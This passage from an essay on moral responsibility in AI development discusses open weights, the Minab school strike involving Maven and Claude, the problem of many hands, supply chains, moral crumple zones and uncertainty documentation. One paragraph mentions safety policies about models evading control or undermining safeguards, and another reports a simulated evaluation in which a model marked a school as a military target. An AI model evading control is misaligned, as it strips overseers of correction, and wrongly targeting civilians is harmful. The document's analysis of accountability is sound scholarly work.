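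Some features of a general-purpose language model support the chained model and others support the fixed one. For AI in general, Grodzinsky and colleagues find that risk, data and lack of control over users support the chained model, while generality supports the fixed one. They treat closeness to the hardware as irrelevant. For language models they settle on the chained model, mainly because the makers choose the training text. They cite evidence that the text used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came disproportionately from young American men.

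Their conclusion is better than some of their reasoning. They call AI risky because it changes as it acquires new information. That was true of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned hate speech from Twitter users in 2016, but most language models stay the same until the developer trains a new version. A tool's generality also matters less than the method suggests. A compiler's author seems innocent mainly because compilers translate programs faithfully and add nothing to their purpose, and she would seem just as innocent if her compiler served only one kind of program. But a language model asked for a fraudulent letter writes the letter, so its makers have contributed to the harmful content.

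The method does not weight the five features, so two careful people could apply it to the same model and disagree. None of the features describes what a particular person did. When the chained model applies, investigators have reason to look at the people who built the software, but they still have to find out who chose the training text and who only formatted it.

### Less control over users, more responsibility

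Surprisingly, the rule about users can give programmers more responsibility when they have less control over who uses their program. Wolf and colleagues imagine a professor who writes a program to show a cybersecurity class how a recent attack worked. If she takes care that only the class can get it, the fixed model applies and she has less responsibility for later uses. If she carelessly posts it on an open website, she has no control over who uses it, and the chained model applies. Grodzinsky and colleagues apply the same reasoning to open-source programmers and conclude that their lack of control increases their responsibility, even if they have done nothing clearly wrong.

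Lack of control normally excuses people. The operator of the uncrewed cargo ship was not to blame for the collision, because his signal could not reach the ship. But the professor controlled the program until she chose to give up that control by posting it, so she has to answer for posting it.

If her university had posted the program against her wishes, she would have had just as little control over its users but much less to answer for. An employed modeller is in this position when her company publishes a model that she wanted to keep private. If the rule applied to her, her managers could increase her responsibility by overruling her. The rule fits the company and the founders of an open-source project much better.

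The rule also conflates control over users with knowledge of them. A firm that sells surveillance software only to a brutal police force knows exactly who its user is, and is more responsible for that reason. Wolf and colleagues also think that a programmer's responsibility fades as her program is built into a second program, and that one into a third, because she finds it harder to predict the uses. But she also has less control over those uses, so by the rule she should be more responsible.

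These difficulties mostly disappear if the rule is about precautions instead of blame. A model's makers should take more care before release the less anyone can do about the model afterwards. A company that can switch off a faulty model within an hour can reasonably test it for less time than a company that can never recall its model.

### Control before and after release

A trained model consists largely of fitted numbers called weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can let anyone download them. If it allows downloads, it permanently loses several ways to control how the model is used.

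| Means of control | The individual modeller | The developer | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of project | Can decline the work, at some cost to herself | Decides what to build | The choice is in the past |
| Testing | Designs and runs tests, and reports the results | Sets the budget, and decides whether a bad result stops the release | The developer can test its own copy, but not every altered version |
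| Access terms | Can only advise | Chooses customers and writes contracts | There is no account to refuse |
| Licence | Chooses it only if the project is hers | Chooses it | It still binds users, if the developer can find them and sue |
| Monitoring | Can build the tools, and read whatever logs her employer keeps | Decides what to record, within its contracts | The developer sees only what users send back, such as crash reports |
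| Updates | Writes the correction | Decides whether to issue it | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | Can only ask for it | Closes accounts or ends contracts | The developer can take down its own copy, but other copies remain |

An employed modeller has most influence over the first two, which come before release. A modeller who publishes her own work holds all seven, so she is responsible if she gives any of them up.

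Filters work better when the model stays on the developer's machines. One of the deepfake project's members pointed out that some rival apps screen for nude pictures, which they can do because every photograph passes through a central server. His own project's software runs on the user's computer, where the user can remove the filter.

Written prohibitions seem to do little by themselves. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of particular real people, mostly on one sharing site. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The variants were adapted from image generators with downloadable weights, and they violated the terms of the sites that hosted them. We cannot tell from the count how many people the terms deterred. But the sites could have removed the files, and a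 determined user can easily ignore a rule that the host does not enforce.

A developer can also be unable to see how a model is used even if it never offered the model for download. A customer that handles secret information may run the model on a closed network, under a contract that limits its use but gives the developer no way to check compliance. Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, made such an arrangement with the US military.

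### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

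The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials told Bloomberg. US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven received the outdated entry and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records, though nobody has explained why. The officials blamed overreliance on Maven, bad intelligence and old satellite images.

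Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. People familiar with its contracts said the government keeps the main responsibility for data quality.

Claude was part of Maven, but accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says Claude scanned and summarised documents, and cites sources who blame human analysts for the error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing targets. None of these accounts shows that Claude handled any document about the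 school.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that he also said the use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. But someone who does not know what Claude did cannot confirm at first hand that its use stayed within the rules. A human decision may also be a weak safeguard. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that operators had very little time to review each target.

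His ignorance is believable. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes an April court filing in which Anthropic argued that it cannot see how Claude works, change it or shut it down once the Pentagon has deployed it. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, writes that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude only hours before the strikes, but that even the military would need months to remove it from its systems.

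Anthropic therefore has a good excuse for not stopping the strike, but a weaker one for being unable to see how Claude was used. Open Magazine's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment* dates Anthropic's partnership with Palantir to November 2024. Anthropic later supplied Claude for classified networks, where it must have expected to see little. Like the professor who posts her program, it chose to give up control, although it gave it to a known customer and kept some limits in its terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Amodei insisted on limits for autonomous weapons and surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". Such limits depend on the customer's honesty when the supplier cannot inspect anything.

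Emil Michael, the under-secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, has argued that the government should have the final say on how the military uses technology. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army has good reasons to keep its suppliers out of its operations. But the government's right to decide how to fight does not oblige a company to supply it on any terms. Anthropic could have asked for an inspector with security clearance who would report failures to the company, or for joint tests with outdated records. The Pentagon might have refused, given that it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during the dispute.

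Anthropic could also have run its own tests on Claude. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that the evaluator Vals ran simulated trials with a newer version, Claude Opus 5.5, and that it marked an Iranian primary school as a target in 69–72% of trials. Although a simulation in November isn't evidence of what happened in February, it shows that a tester can look for this kind of failure without access to a classified network.

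Palantir was closer to the use, because it built the system that recommended targets. After the strike it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and according to Torpey these have already caught some anomalies. The check was therefore technically possible, but Palantir was not necessarily at fault for leaving it out, since the military may never have asked for it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request such features and so do not get them. If Palantir knew that users were relying on a check that did not exist, it should have corrected them, but whether it knew is not public.

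A modeller who helped to train Claude probably had no say in the contract and no clearance to learn about the missions. She could still have tested whether Claude keeps the dates when it summarises old records, and whether it points out contradictions between them. Hospitals and insurers need this as much as armies do, so she had reason to run the test even if she knew nothing about Maven. If she ran it and reported the results honestly, she does not deserve blame for the strike. An engineer at Palantir who worked on the target recommendations knew what they were for, and owes a fuller explanation of how the system treated a record that was years out of date.

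## When many people contribute and none seems responsible

After the strike on the school in Minab, Anthropic, Palantir, the intelligence analysts and the people who approved the target could all point to something that somebody else had done. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute to a single policy in different ways. He proposed judging each official by what that person had caused and could have done differently, and rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everybody together.

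Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies the argument to large organisations in general. Blaming only individuals means either punishing people who could not have prevented the harm or letting a leader "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally excused. He does not object to fining an organisation, but thinks an inquiry should not stop there.

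Thompson's best argument is against the excuse that someone else would have done the same. Members of the deepfake project said this about rival programs, and the excuse is even more tempting in a company, where one employee can usually replace another. Suppose three modellers were each willing to approve a faulty model, and one of them did. If she is excused because the others would have approved it, either of them would have been excused for the same reason, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts her approval as a cause if the model would have needed it without the other two.

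He also advises describing the harm narrowly. Perhaps no single person caused all the damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but somebody failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, an inquiry may never establish which modeller made a lending system discriminatory, but it may well find out who cancelled the test that would have revealed the problem. Thompson thinks inquiries could go much further in this way than they usually do. But he concedes that individuals' faults, added together, often fall well short of the harm their organisation has done.

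### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make this worse, and that many hands is only one of four barriers to accountability. The others are "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Moss and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit the four barriers to examine what machine learning has changed.

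Ordinary software already had many contributors, because several teams wrote it and it relied on other firms' programs and hardware. Machine learning adds more stages. Somebody turns a practical problem into a prediction task, others gather data and choose a type of model, and others train many versions, pick the best by some measure and monitor it in use. A bias that enters with the data can grow when the team picks a version. If the team starts from a model that another company trained, the people who built that model are contributors too. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these stages as a technical problem that people can solve.

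Nissenbaum uses the word "bugs" for faults that programmers describe as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is to blame. Better debugging tools made some of these faults inexcusable. Machine learning has created new ones that are harder to condemn, since no useful model is right every time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy in tests. If it does as well in use, its makers can say they expected the errors. If it does worse, they can call the shortfall a bug and avoid asking whether they were careless. The first excuse is sometimes fair, but somebody decided that 94% was good enough and can explain that decision.

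People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues describe a more respectable version, in which engineers point out that a model's errors fall within a mathematically guaranteed margin, as though nobody had chosen to accept that margin. People blame chance too. Training usually involves shuffling the data, and the paper cites research in which a different order led to surprisingly different performance in a model that detects tumours. A modeller who knows this can train the model several times and report how much the results vary, so she can hardly blame chance if she trains it only once.

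Ownership without liability is almost entirely a practice of companies. They claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for it in the terms of use. Some refuse independent audits, claiming that their systems are trade secrets. Others blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. An employed modeller does not write the terms of use, but they may keep outsiders from examining her work.

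The barriers to accountability can weaken. Many researchers traced discrimination by algorithms to biased or unbalanced data rather than dismissing it as an unavoidable error. They developed methods to reduce it and came to expect other modellers to do the same. Cooper and colleagues would like this to happen with privacy and manipulation too.

### Systems whose parts belong to different firms

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the many hands behind a system increasingly belong to different organisations, although most writers on the problem of many hands assume they belong to one. Software has long contained other firms' components, but a company that installed one had its own copy. Now a company often sends data over the internet to a service that the supplier runs, and gets an answer back. The supplier keeps control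 of that part of the product and can change or withdraw it at any time.

One of their examples is software for supervising university exams that relies on Amazon's facial recognition. If such a service works badly on some groups of people, so does every product built on it. A customer may discover this only when its own product behaves oddly, and then cannot easily tell which supplier's part caused the problem. The chain of suppliers may also differ from one use to the next. When one company's software detects a face in a video, it may call a second company's service to identify the person, and then a third company's to raise an alarm.

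Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm usually knows who it deals with directly, and perhaps who they deal with, but little beyond that. This helps explain why nobody along the chain knows all the risks.

The firms also have unequal power. A supplier with a million customers can dictate terms to each of them, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that the largest suppliers use this position to keep control of their technology while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when it is used. Suppliers that keep this control cannot easily use a lack of control as an excuse.

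Serious harm can build up from fairly ordinary decisions, as in this invented example. A data supplier sells photographs of skin blemishes, in which only 4% of the cancers are on dark skin. A developer trains a model on some of the photographs and tests it on others. The model does worse on dark skin because it has so few examples to learn from. An adapter, a firm that fits someone else's model to a particular task, builds it into an app for family doctors. Doctors complain about false alarms, so the adapter makes the app recommend referral less readily. The deployer is a clinic where half the patients with skin cancer have dark skin.

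| Share of skin cancers found | Light skin | Dark skin | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model, test photographs | 95% | 70% | 94% |
| Adapter's app, same photographs | 92% | 60% | 91% |
| Adapter's app, clinic's patients | 92% | 60% | 76% |

The developer can truthfully advertise a 94% cancer detection rate. The adapter can show that its change lowered that rate by only three percentage points and spared many patients a needless referral. The clinic thought it was buying an app that finds 91% of cancers, but the app misses nearly one in four.

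The clinic's figure is 18 points below the developer's. The adapter's change alone would have lowered it by about 3 points. The difference in patients alone would have lowered it by 11.5, since the original model would have found 82.5% of the clinic's cancers. The remaining 3 or so points arise only from the combination, because the change hurt the model's performance most on dark skin and the clinic sees many patients with dark skin. Even a perfect inquiry could not assign those points to one firm. They are a small example of Thompson's remainder, the harm left over when everyone has answered for their own part.

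### How modellers describe their own part

Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules. Teams need to know only the inputs and outputs of each other's modules, not their inner workings, so each team can work without understanding the rest of the system. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that programmers who work this way also learn what to disregard. A team can judge its module's speed and accuracy on its own. Whether the finished system harms anyone depends on who uses it and on whom, so the team can do its work well and never see the harm. It then seems natural to leave the question of harm to whoever combines the modules, but that person is often making a component for someone else and reasons the same way.

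Their evidence comes from the 27 interviews that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised. They interviewed employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors, all but one of them men. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and they analysed the transcripts for common themes. One interviewee compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment that somebody else had used to make gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation thought the next engineer would know about bias and the client had final responsibility. A technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality software for the defence industry worked on a finished product but was still glad to have programme managers between him and the users.

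Modellers also attribute responsibility to the people above them. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. They let the interviewees decide what "ethics" meant and sorted the answers by theme. In the interviewees' view, the law, employers and clients set the limits of the work, while users and the machines determined much of what happened afterwards. The interviewees accepted some responsibility for the technical choices in between. One said that somebody was always "telling you what to do, not how to do it".

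Those technical choices can matter a great deal. The modellers understood them but lacked authority, which lay with clients who often did not understand them. One interviewee said that when managers ask only for more clicks and profit, the company's adverts can end up on a neo-Nazi site that nobody meant to support. Another took comfort in working for a company they considered highly ethical, but could not remember what the letters in its motto stood for.

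When modellers pass responsibility to users, those users may be unable to take it. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies, whose work included medical software and vehicles. They asked mainly about practical matters, such as how the companies documented decisions. All six interviewees considered ethics useful but said that their development practices took no account of it. They had tried to prevent errors, but expected users to judge the system's advice for themselves. They also thought that users would gain nothing from technical details. A factory worker must then catch the mistakes of a system that nobody has explained to him. This is reasonable only if he can check the output some other way, as a doctor can by ordering a second test.

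Some modellers accept responsibility for later uses. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They sent each interviewee the Australian government's eight principles for ethical AI beforehand and analysed the answers by principle. Accountability, one of the eight, came up in 13 interviews, and opinions differed. One interviewee thought that a technology's creator is as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another said that whether a system works in ten years is outside its makers' control, so they "shouldn't really care about it". A third thought that this kind of accountability did not apply to projects still in research and development.

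The CSIRO interviews also give some support to the excuse of lack of control. One interviewee's team agreed with a client on the criteria for a system's recommendations, but the client then used other criteria to make its decisions. The team could not have prevented this by building the system more carefully.

But some of Widder and Nafus's interviewees had more influence than the pipe-maker thought he had. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to adapt face-detection software to identify people. A skilled person could still do it, but with more work. One modeller watched the videos that a client had supplied for "object tracking" and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would record their breaks as idle time. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

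Interviews show how people explain their work, which may differ from what they do. A modeller may accept responsibility without running better tests, or say she had no choice without ever having tried to object. The samples are small and mostly male, and people who agree to discuss the ethics of their work may think about ethics more than their colleagues do. At CSIRO, 12 of the 21 interviewees led a team or a larger group, so the study provides less evidence about junior staff. All four studies predate ChatGPT. A modeller who adapts a general-purpose language model depends even more on decisions she cannot see, and may well describe her responsibility differently. Comparing interviews with firms' test records and release decisions would better show who had a choice.

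### Where the blame lands

Even when many people contributed to a failure, the public may quickly find someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrows the name of the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it, and this protects the technology.

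One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, misled by the readings they had, shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage and had kept the reactor running. The designers of the control room had also made it hard for anyone to see what was happening.

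In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors eventually secured the driver's conviction, but did not charge Uber.

The conviction may have been just. Someone whose job is to watch the road fails at it if she looks away, and it is easier to prove that one person neglected a clear duty than to prove a crime by a company in which hundreds of people made design decisions. But convicting the driver could not answer every question about the crash. The modellers who trained the car to recognise what was in front of it could say whether they had tested it on people crossing in the middle of a road. Only their managers could explain why the company relied on one person to stay alert through long periods with nothing to do.

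Blame can also fall on the machine, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that this is happening with the most capable AI models. Developers' safety policies, and some laws, describe dangers such as a model evading control or undermining its safeguards, and people say that a model that does this has "gone rogue". Singhal calls this the mirror image of Elish's crumple zone, because the model takes the blame and the people who chose its data, ranked its answers and wrote its principles are overlooked. The criticism of the phrase is fair, but it applies less to the laws, since the EU's AI Act, as Singhal acknowledges, obliges developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents.

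### Three remedies

Thompson would assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. An organisation would appoint specific people to look for faults in the way it works, and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglected this, it would be clear whom to blame, however many people contributed to the harm. They would have to be independent, but they would also need to know the organisation well, and people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. Thompson acknowledges the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

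In the skin-cancer example, the supplier might record skin tone, and the developer might report results separately for light and dark skin. The adapter would repeat the tests after every change, and the clinic would compare its own patients with those in the test photographs. This would work if somebody had thought of skin tone when assigning the tasks. To catch problems nobody has thought of, one party also needs to test the finished product on the people who will depend on it. The adapter seems the best choice, because it made the last change and can ask the clinic for photographs. But no one is in charge of all four firms, so the tasks would have to be set by contracts or the law, and a large supplier can usually refuse terms it dislikes.

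Naming an individual as the responsible party may create a new crumple zone. Widder and Nafus found that engineers looked down on ethical paperwork, and that some teams gave it to contractors. A contractor who signs a form about a model's risks but cannot delay its release is convenient to blame. A named individual needs enough time to do the job and the authority to stop a release. If the employer will not provide both, the employer should be named instead.

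Another remedy is for each firm to inform the next. Many developers already publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performed in tests. Widder and Nafus suggest that each firm could add to the card as the model changes hands, and that customers could routinely question their suppliers. In the skin-cancer example, this would reveal the danger in advance. If the clinic knew that the app finds 92% of cancers on light skin and 60% on dark skin, it could easily work out the 76%, which it could not do from the overall figure of 91%.

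Information does not oblige anyone to act on it, however, and the clinic might buy the app anyway because it was cheap. Firms also have reasons to keep quiet. Widder and Nafus cite a study of start-ups that hid their ethical work from investors, who did not want them to admit to limitations. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that documents about a single stage help much when the problem lies in the connections between firms. Information also has to travel back up the chain. If the clinic reports missed cancers only to the adapter, and the adapter fixes only its own app, other products built on the developer's model will keep missing them.

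The last remedy is to hold the whole group responsible. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a moral version of this, but the idea is easiest to picture as a rule about compensation. A patient whose cancer the app missed could claim from any of the four firms without having to find out which was at fault, and the firms would divide the cost among themselves. Each firm would then have good reason to ask what the others were doing. Cooper and colleagues prefer to put the cost on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, even without proof of fault.

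But if the supplier had warned in writing that few of its photographs showed dark skin, it would still have to share the cost with an adapter that ignored the warning, which is the unfairness Thompson sees in collective blame. A powerful developer might also use its contracts to pass its share to the clinic, which knows the least about the model. Group responsibility makes most sense for the three points that arise only from the combination, because they can't be allocated by finding individual fault.

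It also suits companies better than employees. A company can insure itself and choose its suppliers and customers, whereas the developer's modeller may never have heard of the clinic. If she had to pay a share of the compensation, she would be paying for belonging to the group, not for anything she did. But it is fair to ask her whether she compared the results for light and dark skin, and whom she told about the difference.

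## A duty to state what a model's results mean

The developer's modeller in the skin-cancer example cannot choose the clinic or its patients, but she knows which photographs produced the 94%, and nobody can work that out from the number alone. Bird and colleagues want modellers to explain what their models' outputs mean and how uncertain those outputs are, because only modellers have the knowledge to do so. They accept that this will not deal with every misuse. The proposal is attractive because a modeller can follow it even when other people decide where to use the model.

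Some of what a modeller knows exists only in her head. *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity* (Bennett, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 AI practitioners and observation of another at work in an industry laboratory. The practitioners described using rules of thumb and intuition to get past gaps and ambiguities. An auditor who reruns a modeller's code years later cannot recover the hunches she never wrote down.

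### Why the same probability can mean different things

Suppose a bank has two neural networks, and each gives a 20% chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. A modeller fitted the first by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the past data most probable. Broadly speaking, its 20% estimates how often people with the same recorded features fail to repay. The second is a Bayesian neural network. Its modeller began with a prior, a statement of what she believed about the weights before seeing the data, and then updated it using the data. The 20% from this network expresses her own uncertainty.

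The difference matters most when data are scarce. If the bank has lent to only three people like this applicant, the second network's 20% may come largely from the prior, and a loan officer who takes it for a measured frequency will trust it too much. The first network's 20% would also be unreliable, but the officer would need to ask instead how many similar borrowers it was based on.

A network may have no explicit probability model, because its modeller trained it only to sort past borrowers correctly. Bird and colleagues point out that she has still made judgements. Her choice of score involves a value judgement, and she has assumed that new applicants resemble past borrowers.

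Bird and colleagues follow the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that probability measures a person's belief and that true randomness need not exist. Others disagree, including Höltgen (2026), who argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which includes a choice of what to look at. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because that was the rate among women with a particular genetic mutation. If they had put her in a different category, they could have given her a different number.

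Höltgen considers such numbers useful when they are calibrated, meaning that the predictions for a set of events add up to the number that occur. If the bank makes 100 loans, each with a 20% predicted chance of default, 20 borrowers should default. He adds that calibration has to hold within groups of events that matter equally to the person deciding. Suppose 50 of the loans are for £1,000 and 50 are for £100,000, and five of the smaller loans and 15 of the larger ones default. The total is 20, as predicted, but the bank loses £1.505 million instead of the expected £1.01 million.

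Höltgen's account gives outsiders more to check, since anyone with the repayment records can count the defaults. It helps less with a single forecast in a new epidemic, where there are few similar cases to count. Bird and colleagues say modellers must explain what their probabilities mean, whichever philosophy they hold. That seems right. A lending modeller could do so in a few sentences by saying what data she used, what she assumed, and for which groups she had checked the predictions.

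It is less clear whether the loan officer would then make better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that people have to use a confidence score as its designer intended, but that researchers know little about how people react to calibration. Some uncertainty cannot be expressed as a score. *Beyond Quantification* (2025) gives the example of a doctor wondering whether it is appropriate to document possible domestic abuse. A percentage would not help her much, and a modeller who supplied one could give a false impression of precision.

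### Posterior Belief Assessment

The result of a conventional Bayesian analysis represents the modeller's beliefs only if she believes everything in the model and the prior, which is unrealistic for a network with thousands of parameters. *Posterior Belief Assessment* (Williamson and Goldstein, 2015) proposed that she take ownership of only the few expected values on which a decision depends. Bird and colleagues extend the method to AI systems in general, including those that report no uncertainty.

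They illustrate it with a group at the University of Exeter that tracked new variants of COVID-19 for the British government's scientific advisers. In December 2021 the group ran four models of the new Omicron variant and passed on all the results, leaving the advisers to combine them. Bird and colleagues show how the group's principal investigator could have combined them first:

1. Choose the quantity that matters. This was the number of Omicron cases in each of England's nine regions on 8 December.
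2. State an expectation, and how far out it might be, before seeing the outputs. For London the investigator expected 400 cases. Cases seemed to be doubling every two and a half to three days, and the investigator thought the estimate could be wrong by a couple of days. A doubling to 800 therefore counted as two standard deviations, which makes the standard deviation 200 and the variance, its square, 40,000.
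3. Sort the models into classes, so that the modeller has no reason beforehand to expect one model in a class to give a higher or lower answer than another. The investigator used three classes, ranging from a simple regression on the nine regions to a deep statistical model of 33,755 small areas.
4. State how closely each class should follow reality. For London the investigator gave the simplest class a correlation of 0.75 with the true number and the other two 0.85. In the West Midlands the order was reversed, at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, because the more detailed models learn from neighbouring areas and had no data from Wales.
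5. Run the models and update the expectation.

The formula for the update is:

P_Z(X) = P(X) + Cov(X, Z) Var(Z)^† (Z − P(Z))

X is the true number of cases, and P(X) is the number the modeller expected. Z is the list of the models' estimates, and P(Z) is the list of estimates she expected, so Z − P(Z) is the difference between the two. Cov(X, Z) is the covariance between the truth and the estimates, which is large if she thinks they rise and fall together. Var(Z) describes how much she expected the estimates to vary and overlap, so that two nearly identical models do not count twice. The dagger marks a generalised inverse, which is the equivalent of division for tables of numbers. P_Z(X) is her updated expectation of the number of cases.

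With one model and one region, the formula divides the covariance between London's true number and the simplest model's estimate by the variance of that estimate. The investigator's stated beliefs imply a covariance of about 24,190 and a variance of 28,000, which gives 0.864. If the model's estimate had been 1,000 cases, 600 more than expected, the investigator would have raised their own estimate by 0.864 × 600, or about 518, from 400 to 918.

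With all four models and all nine regions, the figures for London were as follows:

| | Before the outputs | After the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Omicron cases | 400 | 1,125 |
| Variance | 40,000 | 8,127 |
| Range of two standard deviations either side | 0 to 800 | 945 to 1,305 |

The variance fell by 79.7%, so by the investigator's own reckoning the models had resolved about four-fifths of the uncertainty. No number of similar models could have reduced the variance by more than 83.7%, because the stated beliefs implied that 6,526 of the original 40,000 concerned things such models would not reveal.

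The new expectation is well outside the first range, more than three and a half of the original standard deviations above 400. Anyone with the record can see that the investigator first thought the London outbreak was much smaller, and can ask why. They can also question particular judgements, such as the updated expectation of 371 for the North West. This was higher than any model's estimate because the investigator believed the region had closer links to London than the models had captured. A transport planner might have known whether this was true. If the forecast had failed, an inquiry could have used the record to distinguish a bad first guess from misplaced trust in a model, which would not have been possible with four unexplained outputs.

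The example is weaker as evidence that the method works. The investigator reconstructed these beliefs from memory in 2023 instead of stating them in December 2021, so the example lacks the protection against hindsight that Bird and colleagues count among the method's advantages. They acknowledge the reconstruction and explain that the exercise should normally come before anyone reports results. Williamson, who co-wrote the paper, belonged to the Exeter team. The paper also does not compare the result with a final count of cases.

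The 79.7% reduction in variance also needs careful interpretation, because it does not depend on the models' actual estimates. In this method, the new variance depends on the beliefs stated beforehand and on how many models the modeller runs. The investigator would have reported the same reduction if the models had put London at 400 or at 10,000. Estimates far from what was expected should make people wonder whether the first variance was too small, but the formula does not take this into account. The formula also allows negative case numbers. In the North East, the updated range extended below zero, and the paper cuts it off at zero.

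Bird and colleagues prove that the updated expectation is at least as close to the truth as any single model's estimate, but they measure closeness by the modeller's own stated uncertainty, so the proof does not protect against mistaken beliefs. The practical value is that the modeller's beliefs are written down, so someone else can find the mistakes.

Specifying these judgements takes a lot of work. Nine regions require nine variances and 36 covariances, even before the modeller considers the models. The investigator arrived at them by answering hypothetical questions. For example, if London turned out to have 500 cases, the investigator would expect 200 in the South East, up from 180. Williamson and Goldstein concede that their original method needs several extra full analyses and is not feasible if one analysis already uses up the available computing power. Time was also limited, because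 the Exeter team had to produce results every week.

Bird and colleagues reply that if this work is too difficult, we might ask whether anyone should use the system at all. That is a reasonable answer to a bank that wants to automate its lending, since the bank can wait, but it is less reasonable in an epidemic, when ministers have to decide within days and would otherwise have less information. The team could have stated what it expected for London, with a range and two sentences of reasons, in an afternoon. That would have shown the advisers which results the team believed, though it would not have been a full assessment.

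The investigator was also a statistician, not a doctor. Bird and colleagues acknowledge that a medical expert would probably have given better first estimates, though they think the expert would still benefit from seeing the statistician's estimates. A team could instead ask an epidemiologist for the expected number of cases and the modeller for the reliability of each model. Each would then answer for the judgements they were qualified to make. But the updated figure would combine both people's beliefs, and someone would have to be willing to present it as their own.

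### Model cards and datasheets

The usual tool for documenting a model is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 while at Google. A card is meant to cover the model's purpose, test results and limitations, as *MetaGAI* (2026) explains. Datasheets and data cards do a similar job for datasets, recording where the data came from, how people collected them and whom they represent.

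Most evidence about model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models there, with a median length of about 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models and found cards for all but two. About three-quarters of the 500 had some safety information, but only 21% had a policy on acceptable use. Within this group, models with more downloads were not more fully documented, so demand from users does not seem to be improving documentation.

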